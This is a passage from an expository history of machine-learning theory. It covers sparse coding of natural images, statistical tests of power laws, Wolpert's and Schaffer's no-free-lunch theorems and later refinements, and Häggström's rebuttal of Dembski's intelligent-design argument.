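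Other measurements do distinguish photographs from clouds. Ruderman and Bialek found that photographs of the woods had many more nearly flat patches, and many more sharp jumps in brightness, than Gaussian images would have. They compared this with a recording of *The Blue Danube*, whose quiet and loud passages likewise produce an excess of very small and very large values. A learner that relied only on pairwise correlations would miss this structure.

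### Sparse coding

Field had already shown that the best way to describe an image depends on which images one expects. He made one artificial image from scattered dots covering 1% of the pixels, and another by adding up ten gratings. A list of pixels describes the dots compactly because only one value in a hundred differs from zero, whereas a list of gratings needs almost all of its 65,536 values. The second image takes only ten values as a list of gratings, but a high proportion of the 65,536 as a list of pixels. The most compact description of the six natural photographs used small striped patches, each covering a limited area and a limited range of frequencies, rather than pixels or full gratings.

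These patches resemble the receptive fields of simple cells, neurons in the first visual area of the mammalian cortex. A neuron's receptive field is the pattern of light and dark that makes it respond. For a simple cell, this is typically a bar or edge at a particular place, angle and width. In 1996 Olshausen and Field asked whether a learner would find such patterns by itself, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*.

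Their program described each patch of 16 × 16 pixels as a weighted sum of 192 patterns, which began as random noise. It adjusted the weights and the patterns to reduce the sum of the squared error in reconstructing the patch and a penalty for spreading the weight over many patterns. The penalty could, for instance, add log(1 + a²) for each weight a. Two weights of 1 then add 1.39, while a single weight of √2, which has the same total square, adds 1.10. The program therefore had a soft bias towards sparse codes, in which only a few patterns are active at a time.

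The training patches came from ten photographs of the American northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, the great majority of the patterns had become small, oriented edges and bars of various widths. They covered a frequency range of 1.1 octaves on average, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells, and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for simple cells.

The edges seem to have come from the photographs rather than from the program. When Olshausen and Field trained the program on artificial images made of scattered pixels or whole gratings, it recovered pixels or gratings. The power law did not produce the edges either, because Olshausen and Field had already filtered the photographs to flatten most of the spectrum. Principal components analysis, an older method that uses only pairwise correlations, produced patterns unlike those of simple cells, and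 the patterns looked the same when the images' phases were scrambled.

The two methods learned from the same kind of data, but only the one with a bias towards sparse causes found edges. This is good evidence that a preference for sparse codes suits natural images. It is weaker evidence about the brain, because Olshausen and Field chose sparseness with simple cells in mind and showed only that it was enough to produce the main spatial features of those cells' receptive fields. They did not explain why some of these cells respond to movement in one direction, or how neurons at later stages of vision behave.

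### Testing power laws

By the 2000s researchers had reported power laws for earthquakes, wars, cities, websites and much else, often because a graph with logarithmic axes looked straight. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman showed in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2009) that a straight graph is poor evidence of a power law, because other distributions can also look straight over a wide range, including the log-normal, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve. Fitting a line to the graph can also give the wrong exponent. Earlier work had estimated an exponent of 2.44 for the number of interaction partners of yeast proteins, but their method gave 3.1 for the same data.

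Their test first estimates the value above which a power law might hold and the exponent that makes the data most probable. It then generates many artificial data sets from that power law and counts how often the artificial data fit worse than the real data. If they fit worse less than about a tenth of the time, the power law is not plausible. Finally, the test checks whether a rival distribution makes the data more probable.

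They applied the test to 24 data sets and firmly ruled out a pure power law in seven, including earthquakes, forest fires and personal wealth. Overall, they rated the support for a power law as "good" in one data set and moderate in ten, preferred a power law with a cutoff at large values in another ten, and found no support in three. The blog post *Rah Power Laws* cites those three to dispute the claim that most reported power laws had failed, but a reader who accepts only pure power laws could count 13 failures from the same tables.

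Only the words of *Moby Dick* were rated "good". The exponent was 1.95 for the number of words that occur a given number of times, which corresponds to about 1.05 in Zipf's ranking. Even for this data set, the direct comparison with a log-normal was inconclusive. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, later tested more than 30,000 English texts, and the most successful of three versions of the law fitted over 40% of them. Zipf's law therefore describes many texts decently but is not an exact law of language.

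Similar caution is reasonable for image spectra, although Clauset and colleagues tested how often values of different sizes occur rather than spectra. The ImageNet line fits almost perfectly (R² = 0.9993), but it covers only a 12.5-fold range of frequencies.

These failures give little support to the assumption of uniformity. A log-normal distribution of wealth is still extremely uneven, and the pixel calculation depends on correlations, not on whether the spectrum is an exact power law. The exact form matters more for predicting rare extremes, such as the largest earthquakes, and for later theories that use power laws in the data to explain why neural networks improve steadily with more data.

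### What a learner can take from these measurements

The measurements directly support one bias, the expectation that neighbouring pixels are alike, because the correlations are strongest between nearby pixels. If the pixels of every photograph in the world were rearranged by the same fixed shuffle, the images would be exactly as far from uniform as before, and each pixel would be as predictable from the others, but a learner that relied on neighbouring pixels would do badly. The 33,000 bits saved on a photograph of the woods are therefore strong evidence against uniformity, but not evidence for biases in general. They do not even distinguish between a learner that expects objects and one that expects clouds, since an image with scrambled phases offers the same saving.

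Classifying images is also a different task from predicting them. Spectra and sparse codes describe a learner's inputs. A learner that labels photographs must find a function from photographs to labels, and the statistics of the photographs don't constrain that function. If every way of labelling them were equally likely, edges and smooth surfaces would not help the learner label new photographs, just as the examples did not help Mitchell's unbiased program with new cases.

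## 1992 to 1997: the no-free-lunch theorems

Mitchell's unbiased program could not label new items because the hypotheses that fitted its examples always split evenly on the label. Between 1992 and 1997 David Wolpert, Cullen Schaffer and William Macready proved that, because of this even split, all learners, including those with strong biases, do equally well on unseen inputs if every target function has equal weight. The proofs are short, and a table with eight rows shows most of the ideas.

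### Eight problems and five results

Suppose Professors Smith and Jones each write an algorithm for the same eight problems (an example adapted from Wolpert). We label each problem 1 if Smith's algorithm does better on it and 0 if Jones's does. The first five labels are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and we want to predict the other three.

There are 2^8 = 256 ways to label eight problems, and 2^3 = 8 of them agree with the five results. A majority-vote learner predicts that whoever has won more often will keep winning, which gives 1, 1, 1 for the other three problems. The opposite learner predicts a reversal, which gives 0, 0, 0.

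| True labels of problems 6, 7 and 8 | Correct by majority vote | Correct by the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 |

Each column adds up to 12, so both learners average 1.5 correct out of 3. The spread of scores is also the same, with one 3, three 2s, three 1s and one 0. Majority vote beats its opposite on four targets and loses on four.

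If a learner predicts 1, 0, 1, one target matches it in all three places, three differ from it in one place, three in two places and one in all three. The same counts hold for any other prediction, however the learner arrived at it.

"Smith always wins" fits four of the five known results and "Jones always wins" fits only one, yet the two learners tie on the three unseen problems. In 1992 Wolpert's *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* gave a general proof that reasoning alone cannot justify a link between how well a rule fits its training set and how well it predicts outside it. Anyone who trusts a rule because it fits the data is therefore assuming something about the physical world.

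### The general proof

Suppose there are finitely many inputs and r possible outputs, and that the training set leaves at least one input unseen. All targets start with equal weight, and the training set eliminates those that contradict it. The remaining targets take every combination of values on the unseen inputs. At any unseen input, each of the r outputs is therefore correct for exactly 1/r of them. Whatever the learner predicts there, it is right for 1/r of the remaining targets and wrong for the others. This is true at every unseen input, so the average off-training-set error is

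1 − 1/r

for every learner. It comes to 1/2 for the professors and 18/19, or about 95%, for the number puzzle.

The result holds for each training set, so it also holds on average over training sets, provided that the choice of training inputs does not depend on the outputs at the remaining inputs. It also covers randomized learners, since their average performance is a weighted average of the average performances of deterministic learners.

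Wolpert wrote in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) that for any two learners A and B, there are "as many" targets on which A has the lower expected error as targets on which B does. This is literally true for a single training set, as in the table. Over many training sets, one learner can have slightly lower error on many targets and much higher error on a few, so the comparison has to weight each target by the size of the difference.

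### Schaffer's conservation law

Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, proved a version that allows for noise. Harris (2001), in *Information Gain Versus Gain Ratio*, restates it for learners that assign one of two labels. Each input i has a probability V(i) of receiving the label 1, so V(6) = 0.9 would mean Smith wins nine out of ten contests on problem 6. We average equally over all possible settings of these probabilities instead of counting targets equally.

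If problem 6 is unseen and the learner predicts 1, it is right with probability V(6). If it predicts 0, it is right with probability 1 − V(6). Averaged over all values of V(6) from 0 to 1, both are 1/2. The training set cannot help the learner choose, because in this average the probabilities at the seen inputs are independent of V(6). Every learner therefore has an average accuracy of 1/2 on unseen inputs, and for any two learners L₀ and L₁

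∫ [accuracy of L₀ − accuracy of L₁] dV = 0,

as long as there are fewer training examples than inputs that can occur.

If we measure performance relative to the 50% that guessing would achieve, any success in some situations must be offset by equal failure in others. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* quotes Schaffer's description of generalisation as "a zero-sum enterprise". The paper accepts Schaffer's law as true but objects that it sums results without weighting them by how probable each target is, which would make sense only in a uniformly random universe.

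Schaffer's law also doesn't identify the problems on which a particular learner does better. Harris tried to work this out for two decision-tree learners that differ only in how they choose the next question. One chooses the question that best sorts the training examples, which favours questions with many possible answers. In a survey of 1,473 Indonesian wives, the best first question for predicting contraceptive use was the number of children, but given a random sample of ten women, this learner asked for the wife's age. Age has 34 possible values, so it split the ten women into groups of one or two that looked almost perfectly sorted. The other learner corrects for the number of possible answers, and it asked about education instead. By Schaffer's law, if this correction improves predictions on some problems, it must make them worse on others. According to Harris's analysis, one case where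 it does harm is when all the questions are about equally informative.

### The inner-product formula

Suppose now that some targets are more probable than others. Wolpert derived a formula for how well a learner does in this case. For the average error after a training set d, it amounts to

E(C | d) = Σ_h Σ_f P(h | d) · P(f | d) · C(f, h).

Here P(h | d) describes only the learner, and is the probability that it returns the rule h after seeing d. P(f | d) describes only the world, and is the probability that the target is f, given d. C(f, h) is the off-training-set error of h when the target is f. The formula is a generalised inner product, which multiplies the entries of two lists and adds up the results. A learner does well when it gives high probability to rules that agree with the probable targets, and Wolpert calls such a learner "aligned" with the world.

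In the professors example, a learner's expected score is the sum of its scores in the table, each multiplied by the probability of its row. If every row has probability 1/8, both learners have an expected score of 1.5. Suppose instead that one professor is better and wins each problem with probability 80%, and that at the start each professor is equally likely to be the better one. After Smith has won four of the first five problems, the odds that Smith is better are 64 to 1. The expected score is then 2.37 out of 3 for majority vote and 0.63 for its opposite.

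We can also imagine a prior that is identical except that it reverses the labels of problems 6, 7 and 8. The five known results are equally probable under both priors, so they do not help us tell which is right. Under the reversed prior, however, the expected number of correct predictions is 0.63 for majority vote and 2.37 for its opposite.

### As many priors as targets

The reversal works for any prior, so every prior that favours majority vote has a counterpart that favours the opposite method by the same amount. Wolpert proved a similar result for any two methods by averaging over priors instead of targets.

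Suppose we average equally over all possible priors. By symmetry, each target then has the same average weight. A learner's expected error under a prior is the sum of its errors on the targets, each multiplied by that target's weight. Averaging over priors therefore gives the same result as averaging uniformly over targets, where all learners have the same average error. If one method does better than another under some priors, it must do correspondingly worse under the rest. Wolpert therefore warned that an uneven distribution of problems does not by itself favour any particular method.

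The theorem still assumes uniformity, but over priors instead of targets, and anyone who doubts that all targets are equally likely can also doubt that all priors are. Wolpert treats the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing methods and does not recommend it, but does apply the argument to science as a whole. If the inputs are possible experiments and the target is the laws of physics, a scientist whose theories predict the results of new experiments well in some universes will do worse than a rival in others, even if all these universes have produced identical data so far.

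### Choosing the worst method on purpose

Researchers often answer such worries by testing their methods. In cross-validation, they hold back part of the training data, train several candidate methods on the rest and pick the one that best predicts the part they held back. They then train that method on all the data. Wolpert compared this with anti-cross-validation, which follows the same steps but picks the candidate that predicts worst.

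We can try cross-validation and anti-cross-validation on the professors, using each to choose between majority vote and its opposite. We hold back each of the five results in turn and predict it from the other four. Majority vote predicts 1 every time and is right four times out of five, while its opposite is right once. Cross-validation therefore picks majority vote, and anti-cross-validation picks the opposite. As the table shows, both choices average 1.5 correct predictions on the remaining problems.

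The general proof needs only one extra step, which is to show that cross-validation is itself a learner. Once the list of candidates is fixed, cross-validation takes a training set and returns predictions. Anti-cross-validation does too, so the theorem applies to both. In *No Free Lunch for Cross-Validation*, Zhu and Rohwer (1996) used numerical examples to confirm that the theorem holds for cross-validation, which many people had believed was an exception.

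Wolpert (1995), in the working paper behind the 1996 results, also held the target fixed and averaged over hypotheses, which gives conclusions that hold under every prior. Suppose that Smith wins all of the last three problems. Of the 256 possible rules for labelling eight problems, 48 are right about at least four of the first five. Their predictions for the last three are still spread evenly over the eight combinations, so on average they get 1.5 right. If the candidates are an arbitrary selection of rules, a good record on earlier problems therefore does not predict success on later ones.

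For one natural restriction on the learners, Wolpert even found that anti-cross-validation was the better choice. For example, if every candidate is right about exactly six of the eight problems, one that got all five known results right will get only one of the remaining three right, while one that got three of the five right will get all the remaining three right.

In practice, people design candidates with particular problems in mind, so the candidates are not arbitrary and differ in overall accuracy. The theorems therefore give no reason to expect cross-validation to fail in practice. They show that its success depends on a relationship between the candidates and the problems, and Wolpert writes that nobody has formalised the required assumption. He also remarks that it is difficult to produce actual targets on which anti-cross-validation wins. Scientists argue about whether to prefer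 smooth or simple functions, but nobody disputes judging theories by data not used to form them.

### The theorem for search

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) moved from prediction to search. An engineer might want the cheapest of a huge number of designs but have to test each one to learn its cost. A search algorithm uses the results so far to decide which design to test next. Examples include hill climbing, which moves to the best neighbouring design, and evolutionary algorithms, which combine and alter the best designs found so far.

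Three closed boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, so there are eight ways to fill them. We may open two boxes to look for a 1. The first box we open contains a 0 in four of the eight cases, and the second contains a 0 in two of those four. So we fail in two of the eight cases whichever boxes we choose, even if we let the first result determine which box to open second.

The proof for any number of points repeats this step. Let there be |X| points and |Y| possible values, and choose any sequence of m values. The algorithm's first point has the required value in 1/|Y| of all functions. The values at unvisited points are still completely free, so wherever the algorithm goes next, 1/|Y| of the remaining functions have the required value there. After m steps, exactly

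|Y|^(|X| − m)

functions produce the sequence, and this number does not depend on the algorithm. Any measure of performance based on the sequence, such as the lowest cost found, therefore has the same uniform average for all algorithms. If we are looking for a high point, hill climbing does no better on average than hill descending or random search.

Wolpert and Macready extended the theorem to algorithms that make random choices and to some problems that change during the search. They also described alignment geometrically, treating each algorithm and each prior as an arrow in a space with one dimension for every function. For any sequence of values, the algorithms' arrows all make the same angle with the arrow of the uniform prior, so they form a cone around it. The best algorithm for another prior is the one whose arrow points closest to that prior's direction. They argued that years of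 research on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, had produced algorithms aligned with the cases people care about. Nobody had written down the distribution of those cases, and they thought doing so would be difficult.

The theorem also provides a practical benchmark. Suppose a function's values run from 1 to 100 and we want one of 10 or less. Averaged over all functions, the probability that ten tests all fail to find one is 0.9^10, or about 35%, whatever the algorithm. An algorithm that fails this often on a real problem does no better than it would on a function picked at random, so there is little reason to think it suits the problem.

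Two algorithms with the same average performance can still differ in how much they win or lose by on particular functions. Wolpert and Macready constructed two algorithms for a search over three points, with a scoring rule under which one beats the other by two points on one function and never loses by two on any function. Its averages are still no better, because it loses by smaller amounts more often. Wolpert suggested that cross-validation may have a similar advantage over anti-cross-validation. Someone who mainly wants to avoid losing by a large margin would then have a reason to prefer cross-validation.

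### Conditions of the theorems

The search theorem counts only visits to new points. Someone who opens the same box twice finds a 1 in four of the eight cases, instead of the six for two different boxes. Many real algorithms return to old points, so Wolpert and Macready compared algorithms that had tested the same number of different points, and ignored computing time. They also excluded methods such as branch and bound, which use knowledge of how partial solutions contribute to the objective value.

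The learning theorems likewise measure error only on unseen inputs, so memorising the training set does not improve the score. When the training set is a tiny part of the domain, the error over all inputs is nearly the same as the error over unseen ones. Wolpert argues that this does not provide a way around the theorems, because the usual guarantees of learning theory concern a different question.

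Suppose we choose 361 rules for assigning one of two labels before seeing 20 different examples. If all targets are equally likely, the chance that any of the rules fits all 20 is at most 361/2^20, or about one in 2,900. In this sense, a guarantee that good fits are rarely misleading is correct. But a rule that did fit would still be wrong on half of the unseen inputs on average. The guarantee limits the probability of a misleading fit before we see any data, whereas Wolpert's theorem gives the error to expect afterwards. In practice, a perfect fit would convince most people that the targets were not uniformly random. They can conclude this only if their prior, like the mixture of lines and arbitrary functions in the number puzzle, already gave some weight to other possibilities.

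The proof also requires a loss function that gives every guess the same loss when averaged over all possible true outputs. Zero-one loss meets this condition, but squared error does not. With outputs from 0 to 18, always guessing 9 has an average squared error of 30, while always guessing 0 has one of 111. Wolpert's companion paper, *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), deals with differences between learners that remain despite the theorems. The differences that arise from the loss function do little to justify induction. Guessing 9 does well because 9 is in the middle of the range, whatever the training set contains, and Wolpert showed that even with such losses a learner does no better on average than a randomised version of itself.

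### The textbook version

Many students meet a different theorem under the same name in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014). This theorem concerns the worst case instead of the average. For any learner that assigns one of two labels, if the number of training examples is less than half the number of possible inputs, there is a problem that some rule solves perfectly but on which the learner has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

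*Machine Learning Theory Lecture 4* (Harvey, 2018) gives a short proof. To find a hard problem, we pick 2m inputs, label each by a coin toss, and draw examples from them uniformly at random. The m training examples cover at most half of the inputs, so a fresh draw is unseen with probability at least 1/2. The learner has no information about an unseen input's label, so it is wrong half the time. Its expected error over all inputs is therefore at least 1/4. This is an average over all possible labellings, so for at least one labelling the learner's expected error is at least 1/4.

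The last step turns the bound on the average error into a bound on a probability. Let q be the probability that the error on this problem is at least 1/8. The error is at most 1 in that case and below 1/8 otherwise, so the average is at most q + (1 − q)/8. Since the average is at least 1/4, q must be at least 1/7.

The bound gets worse for the learner as the domain grows. If there are at least k times as many inputs as examples, then on some problem the learner's expected error is at least 1/2 − 1/(2k), which is 45% when k = 10. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, has since written out the proof of the textbook theorem in a form that a computer can check.

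This version counts errors on all inputs and does not give equal weight to all targets. It is also weaker, because it does not imply that learners tie. A learner that memorises its examples can do better on every problem than one that contradicts them, and the theorem still holds for both. As Sutherland (2024) explains in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, the hard problem depends on the learner and on the number of examples. For 100 examples it may involve only 200 inputs, and a learner that memorised 2,000 examples from the same source would have seen nearly all of them. The theorem rules out a single number of examples that would be enough for every problem, but it allows a learner to succeed on each one given enough examples.

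Sutherland also states the theorem for restricted classes of rules. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For rules of the form "positive if below some threshold", it is 1, because no such rule labels the lower of two numbers negative and the higher one positive. If the VC dimension is at least 2m, the coin-tossing argument applies within the class, and m examples are not enough. If the VC dimension is finite, some finite number of examples is enough for every problem that a rule in the class solves.

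As with Pearl's observation about the size of a class, this guarantee does not require the rules to be simple. Sutherland points out that reversing every rule's label wherever some function g is negative does not change the VC dimension, however complicated g is. If the rules could label a set of inputs in every possible way before the reversal, they still can afterwards.

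## From 1995: which problems the theorems cover

The theorems of the 1990s give every possible function the same weight. From 1995, other researchers asked what this weighting assumes and on which other collections of problems all algorithms would perform equally well on average.

### What equal weights assume

Rao, Gordon and Spears argued in 1995 that equal weights describe one particular kind of world, a uniformly random one, even though they can seem neutral to someone who knows nothing about the world. Häggström showed in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* (2007) that choosing a function at random with equal weights is the same as choosing each of its values separately with a fair die. Two dice produce all 36 pairs equally often exactly when both are fair and neither affects the other. So anyone who gives equal weight to the 256 ways of labelling the professors' eight problems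 has already assumed that the first five results are irrelevant to the other three.

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, point out that the average includes problems whose labels follow no system. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that the uniform distribution is in effect an explicit assumption that learning is impossible. A proof that starts from this assumption can't be evidence for it. Wolpert never claimed that the distribution describes the world. The objection doesn't affect the mathematics, but it weakens a common reading of the theorems, that all learning methods are equally unjustified.

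### Closure under permutation

In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley found that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over a class of equally likely functions if and only if the class is closed under permutation (explained in Igel and Toussaint, 2003, *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*). This means that shuffling the inputs of any function in the class always produces a function that is also in the class.

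Suppose we know that one of three boxes contains a 1 and the other two contain a 0, so the possibilities are 100, 010 and 001. Shuffling the boxes turns each of these into one of the three, so the class is closed. Whatever order we open the boxes in, we find the 1 on the first try in one case, the second in another and the third in the remaining one, so we need two tries on average. Now suppose we learn that the third box never contains the 1. Swapping boxes 2 and 3 would turn 010 into 001, which we have ruled out, so the class is no longer closed. Finding the 1 now takes 1.5 tries on average if we open the boxes in the order 1, 2, 3, and 2.5 if we open them in the order 3, 1, 2.

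Häggström compares the tie to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled deck face down on a table. We know which cards are in the deck but not where any of them lies, so no order of turning them over is better than another. Igel and Toussaint give the average number of tests needed to find one of n good points among |X| points as (|X| + 1)/(n + 1), which is 2 for the boxes and 26.5 for the ace.

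The condition applies to search but not to prediction. If exactly one box contains a 1, all search algorithms perform equally well on average across its possible positions. But once we find the 1 in box 1, a learner that predicts 0 for the other boxes is always right, and one that predicts 1 is always wrong.

### Counting the closed classes

In *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* (2001), Igel and Toussaint counted how many classes are closed. Shuffling the inputs never changes how often a function takes each value, and any two functions with the same counts are shuffles of each other. A closed class therefore contains either all the functions with a given set of counts or none of them. With |X| points and |Y| possible values, the number of non-empty closed classes is

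2^C(|X| + |Y| − 1, |X|) − 1,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The total number of non-empty classes is 2^(|Y|^|X|) − 1.

Three boxes can hold zero, one, two or three 1s, which gives four groups of functions. A closed class contains either all of a group or none of it, so 2⁴ − 1 = 15 of the 255 non-empty classes are closed. For eight points and two values, as in the professors example, there are nine groups, so 511 of the 2^256 − 1 non-empty classes are closed, a fraction of about 4 × 10^−75. The paper's printed figure, below 10^−170, does not match its own formula.

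Igel and Toussaint inferred that someone who cares about only some of the possible functions can almost certainly ignore the theorem, provided that this class of functions is chosen at random. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, objects that the problems people care about are not drawn at random from all classes, and that the probability of drawing any particular class is tiny, whether or not it is closed under permutation. Treating all classes as equally likely repeats the mistake of treating all functions as equally likely.

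Igel and Toussaint also gave a better argument, based on neighbouring points. Suppose that one function in a class has values from 0 to 10, but no function in the class changes by as much as 10 between neighbours. If we shuffle that function's inputs so that its lowest and highest points become neighbours, the shuffled function breaks the limit, so the class is not closed. Photographs are a familiar example, because scrambling the pixels of a landscape produces an image that no camera would record.

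In Schaffer's tests of decision trees, the label that copied the first attribute and the label that depended on parity are each true for 16 of the 32 combinations of attributes, so each is a shuffle of the other. The search theorem therefore does not apply if someone expects to meet the first kind of target more often than the second. Researchers still check, for new classes of problems, whether shuffling can take a function outside the class. *Optimization of Sums of Bivariate Functions* (2025), for example, considers functions that are sums of parts with two variables each. It gives one such function of six binary inputs and a shuffle that turns it into a function that cannot be written as such a sum.

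### Unequal weights

Igel and Toussaint then let some functions be more probable than others. All search algorithms still tie if and only if functions that take each value the same number of times are equally probable. For example, if there is a 90% chance that exactly one of three boxes contains a 1 and a 10% chance that all three do, the algorithms tie as long as 100, 010 and 001 each have a probability of 30%.

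To see why the condition is necessary, suppose the boxes contain 100 with probability 1/2 and 001 with probability 1/4. One algorithm always opens the boxes in the order 1, 2, 3, and another in the order 3, 2, 1. An algorithm scores 1 if it observes the sequence 1, 0, 0, and 0 otherwise. The first algorithm's average score is 1/2 and the second's is 1/4, so they do not tie.

An exact tie requires exactly equal probabilities, which hardly any real source of problems would have. But small departures from equality have small effects. If the probabilities of 100, 010 and 001 are 34%, 33% and 33%, the best order takes 1.99 tries on average and the worst takes 2.01. Igel and Toussaint therefore claim only that a "Free Appetizer" is possible when the condition fails. Some algorithm then has an advantage, but the theorem does not establish which one or how large the advantage is.

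### Continuous domains and contests

The search theorem concerns a finite list of points, but an engineer adjusting a temperature can choose from a continuum. Auger and Teytaud argued in 2010 that free lunches are normal on continuous domains. Continuous functions show why. For all searches to perform equally well, a randomly chosen function's values at two points would need the same joint statistics whether the points were a hundred degrees apart or a millionth of a degree apart. But a continuous function's values at two points converge as the points approach each other. If the statistics are the same for every pair, the values must be equal for every pair, so the function is constant. Some search therefore has an advantage over another unless all the functions are constant.

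According to McDermott, Rowe and colleagues replied that Auger and Teytaud's result comes from framing the question incorrectly. If we replace probabilities with sets of functions that are closed under permutation, the tie extends to infinite domains. Such sets include functions that jump wildly between neighbouring points. The advantage in the continuous case depends on continuity, which, like a limit on steepness, is an assumption about how values at neighbouring points are related.

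The search theorem covers algorithms judged only on values they have observed. Wolpert and Macready later studied searches for a champion that must also face opponents it has not yet played. These searches allow a free lunch, meaning that some methods do better than others on average even when all functions have equal weight. Suppose that strategies A and B could each play two opponents, and that all 16 tables of wins and losses are equally likely. We may watch two games before naming a champion, and we succeed only if it beats both opponents. One plan is to test A against both opponents and name B unless A wins twice, which succeeds in 7 of the 16 cases. Another is to test A and B against the same opponent and name one that won, which succeeds in 6.

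The difference arises because the score depends on games nobody has watched. This difference doesn't support induction, because no game in this example provides information about another.

### Failure without an average

All these results compare averages, and critics can always dispute the weights. In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) reached a pessimistic conclusion without using weights. Belot considered a learner that watches an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses each bit before it appears. The learner succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on.

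Once a method stops making mistakes, its own guesses determine the rest of the sequence, so the finite stretch before that point is enough to identify each sequence it learns. We can number all finite stretches 1, 2, 3 and so on, so we can also number the sequences the method learns. There are too many infinite sequences to number in this way. In this sense, every method fails on incomparably more sequences than it learns. Every method also has what Belot calls an "evil twin", which always makes the opposite guess and learns none of the same sequences.

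The philosopher Hilary Putnam had found a related limit for computer programs. Given any program that predicts bits, we can build a sequence by writing down, at each step, the bit it did not predict. The program gets every bit of this sequence wrong, even though the sequence follows a definite rule that a second program can use to generate it. We can always build another program that learns this sequence and everything the first one learned, so for every program there is a better one.

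Belot also considered a more lenient standard, which allows endless errors as long as their share shrinks to zero. A method that always guesses 0 succeeds on every sequence in which 1s become rare enough, and there are uncountably many of these. Belot compares sizes in another way, which we can picture as a game where two players take turns extending a sequence by as many bits as they like. A set is called meagre if one of the players can always keep the finished sequence out of it. On every turn, a player who wants the learner to fail can add bits that contradict its guesses until more than half of all its guesses so far have been wrong. The share of errors then never settles at zero, so the sequences on which the learner succeeds form a meagre set.

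A meagre set of sequences can still be probable. A fair coin lands heads half the time in the long run with probability 1, yet the sequences with this property form a meagre set, because a player can always add a long run of heads. The simpler count doesn't imply that failure is likely either. We can number all the sequences that computer programs generate, and a single method learns every one of them, although by Putnam's argument no program can carry out that method. Belot's theorems show that no method works everywhere, but how often a method fails in practice depends on which sequences occur.

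### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that no learner succeeds everywhere but deny that this puts all learning algorithms on a par. They distinguish data-only algorithms, which need only examples, from model-dependent algorithms, which also need the user to supply a class of rules. Empirical risk minimisation, the standard model-dependent algorithm, returns the rule in the class with the lowest training error. In the number puzzle, the same algorithm returns x if we supply the class of lines and the cubic rule if we supply the x³ − 4x² family, so the bias comes from the class.

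We can reasonably expect a learning algorithm to do as well as possible with whatever class of rules we give it. Learning theory proves that, for suitably limited classes and with enough examples, empirical risk minimisation probably returns a rule nearly as accurate as the best in the class. A procedure that returned the rule with the highest training error would have no such guarantee. Similarly, cross-validation is preferable to anti-cross-validation because it tends to pick a candidate close to the best one available.

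This is compatible with Wolpert's proof that the two methods tie on average. Over a large domain, nearly every target disagrees with any fixed candidate on about half of the inputs. With only a few candidates, the best is then hardly more accurate than the worst, so picking it gains almost nothing. Cross-validation is useful when the candidates differ substantially in accuracy, as they usually do in practice.

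The justification is conditional, because an algorithm that does as well as possible with its class can still underfit. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it is a mistake to demand a general principle that the world is suited to induction, and they find this mistake both in Hume and in debates about the theorems. They think, as Norton does, that support for an inference comes from knowledge of its particular subject. This view explains how an engineer can have good reasons for choosing one algorithm over another, but not why engineers so often manage to supply a suitable class.

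### Dembski's argument against evolution

William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, applied the search theorem to biology in his book *No Free Lunch* (2002). In a passage Häggström quotes, Dembski claims to demonstrate "the inadequacy of the Darwinian mechanism to generate specified complexity". Specified complexity is his term for the kind of organisation found in large animals and plants.

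Dembski begins with blind search, which tries DNA sequences at random. Häggström agrees that this would fail. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, there are roughly 10^1,800,000,000 sequences up to that length, and finding a complex organism would probably take at least 10^1000 attempts. Dembski adds that no search algorithm beats blind search on average. He infers that natural selection should fail too, unless something has matched the fitness function, which measures how well an organism with given DNA does, to the way selection searches. He concludes that "all our evidence points to intelligence" as the source of specified complexity.

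The first step depends on how rare the targets are, since a random landscape can be easy to search when targets are common. The Panda's Thumb's *Intelligent Design explained* (2006) reports Thomas English's calculation that 916 random tests have a 99.99% chance of finding a point better than 99% of the domain, however large the domain is. Complex organisms are far rarer than one point in a hundred, so Dembski needs the second step, which assumes that fitness functions are uniformly random.

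Häggström argued that this assumption conflicts with the facts. If every fitness function were equally likely, the fitness of one DNA sequence would provide no information about the fitness of any other. Changing a single letter in a healthy person's DNA would then be as bad as writing a new genome at random, which would almost certainly produce no living thing. In reality, an organism usually survives a single change. Given the human mutation rate, none of us would be here otherwise. Similar DNA sequences tend to have similar fitness, which allows a search by small steps to do better than blind search.

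Dembski also asked where such a convenient fitness function could come from. Häggström answers that throughout science, similar causes tend to have similar effects. Two genomes that differ by one letter build nearly the same body, so we should expect their fitness to be related. When Dembski and Robert Marks defended the argument, Häggström replied that a uniform distribution is a modelling assumption and, like any other, has to fit the evidence, according to The Panda's Thumb's *Häggström* (2007). One can still ask why nature has regularities at all, but that question applies to falling stones as much as to animals. Clustering shows that the theorem is no obstacle to evolution by selection, though biologists need other evidence to prove that selection produced any particular organ.

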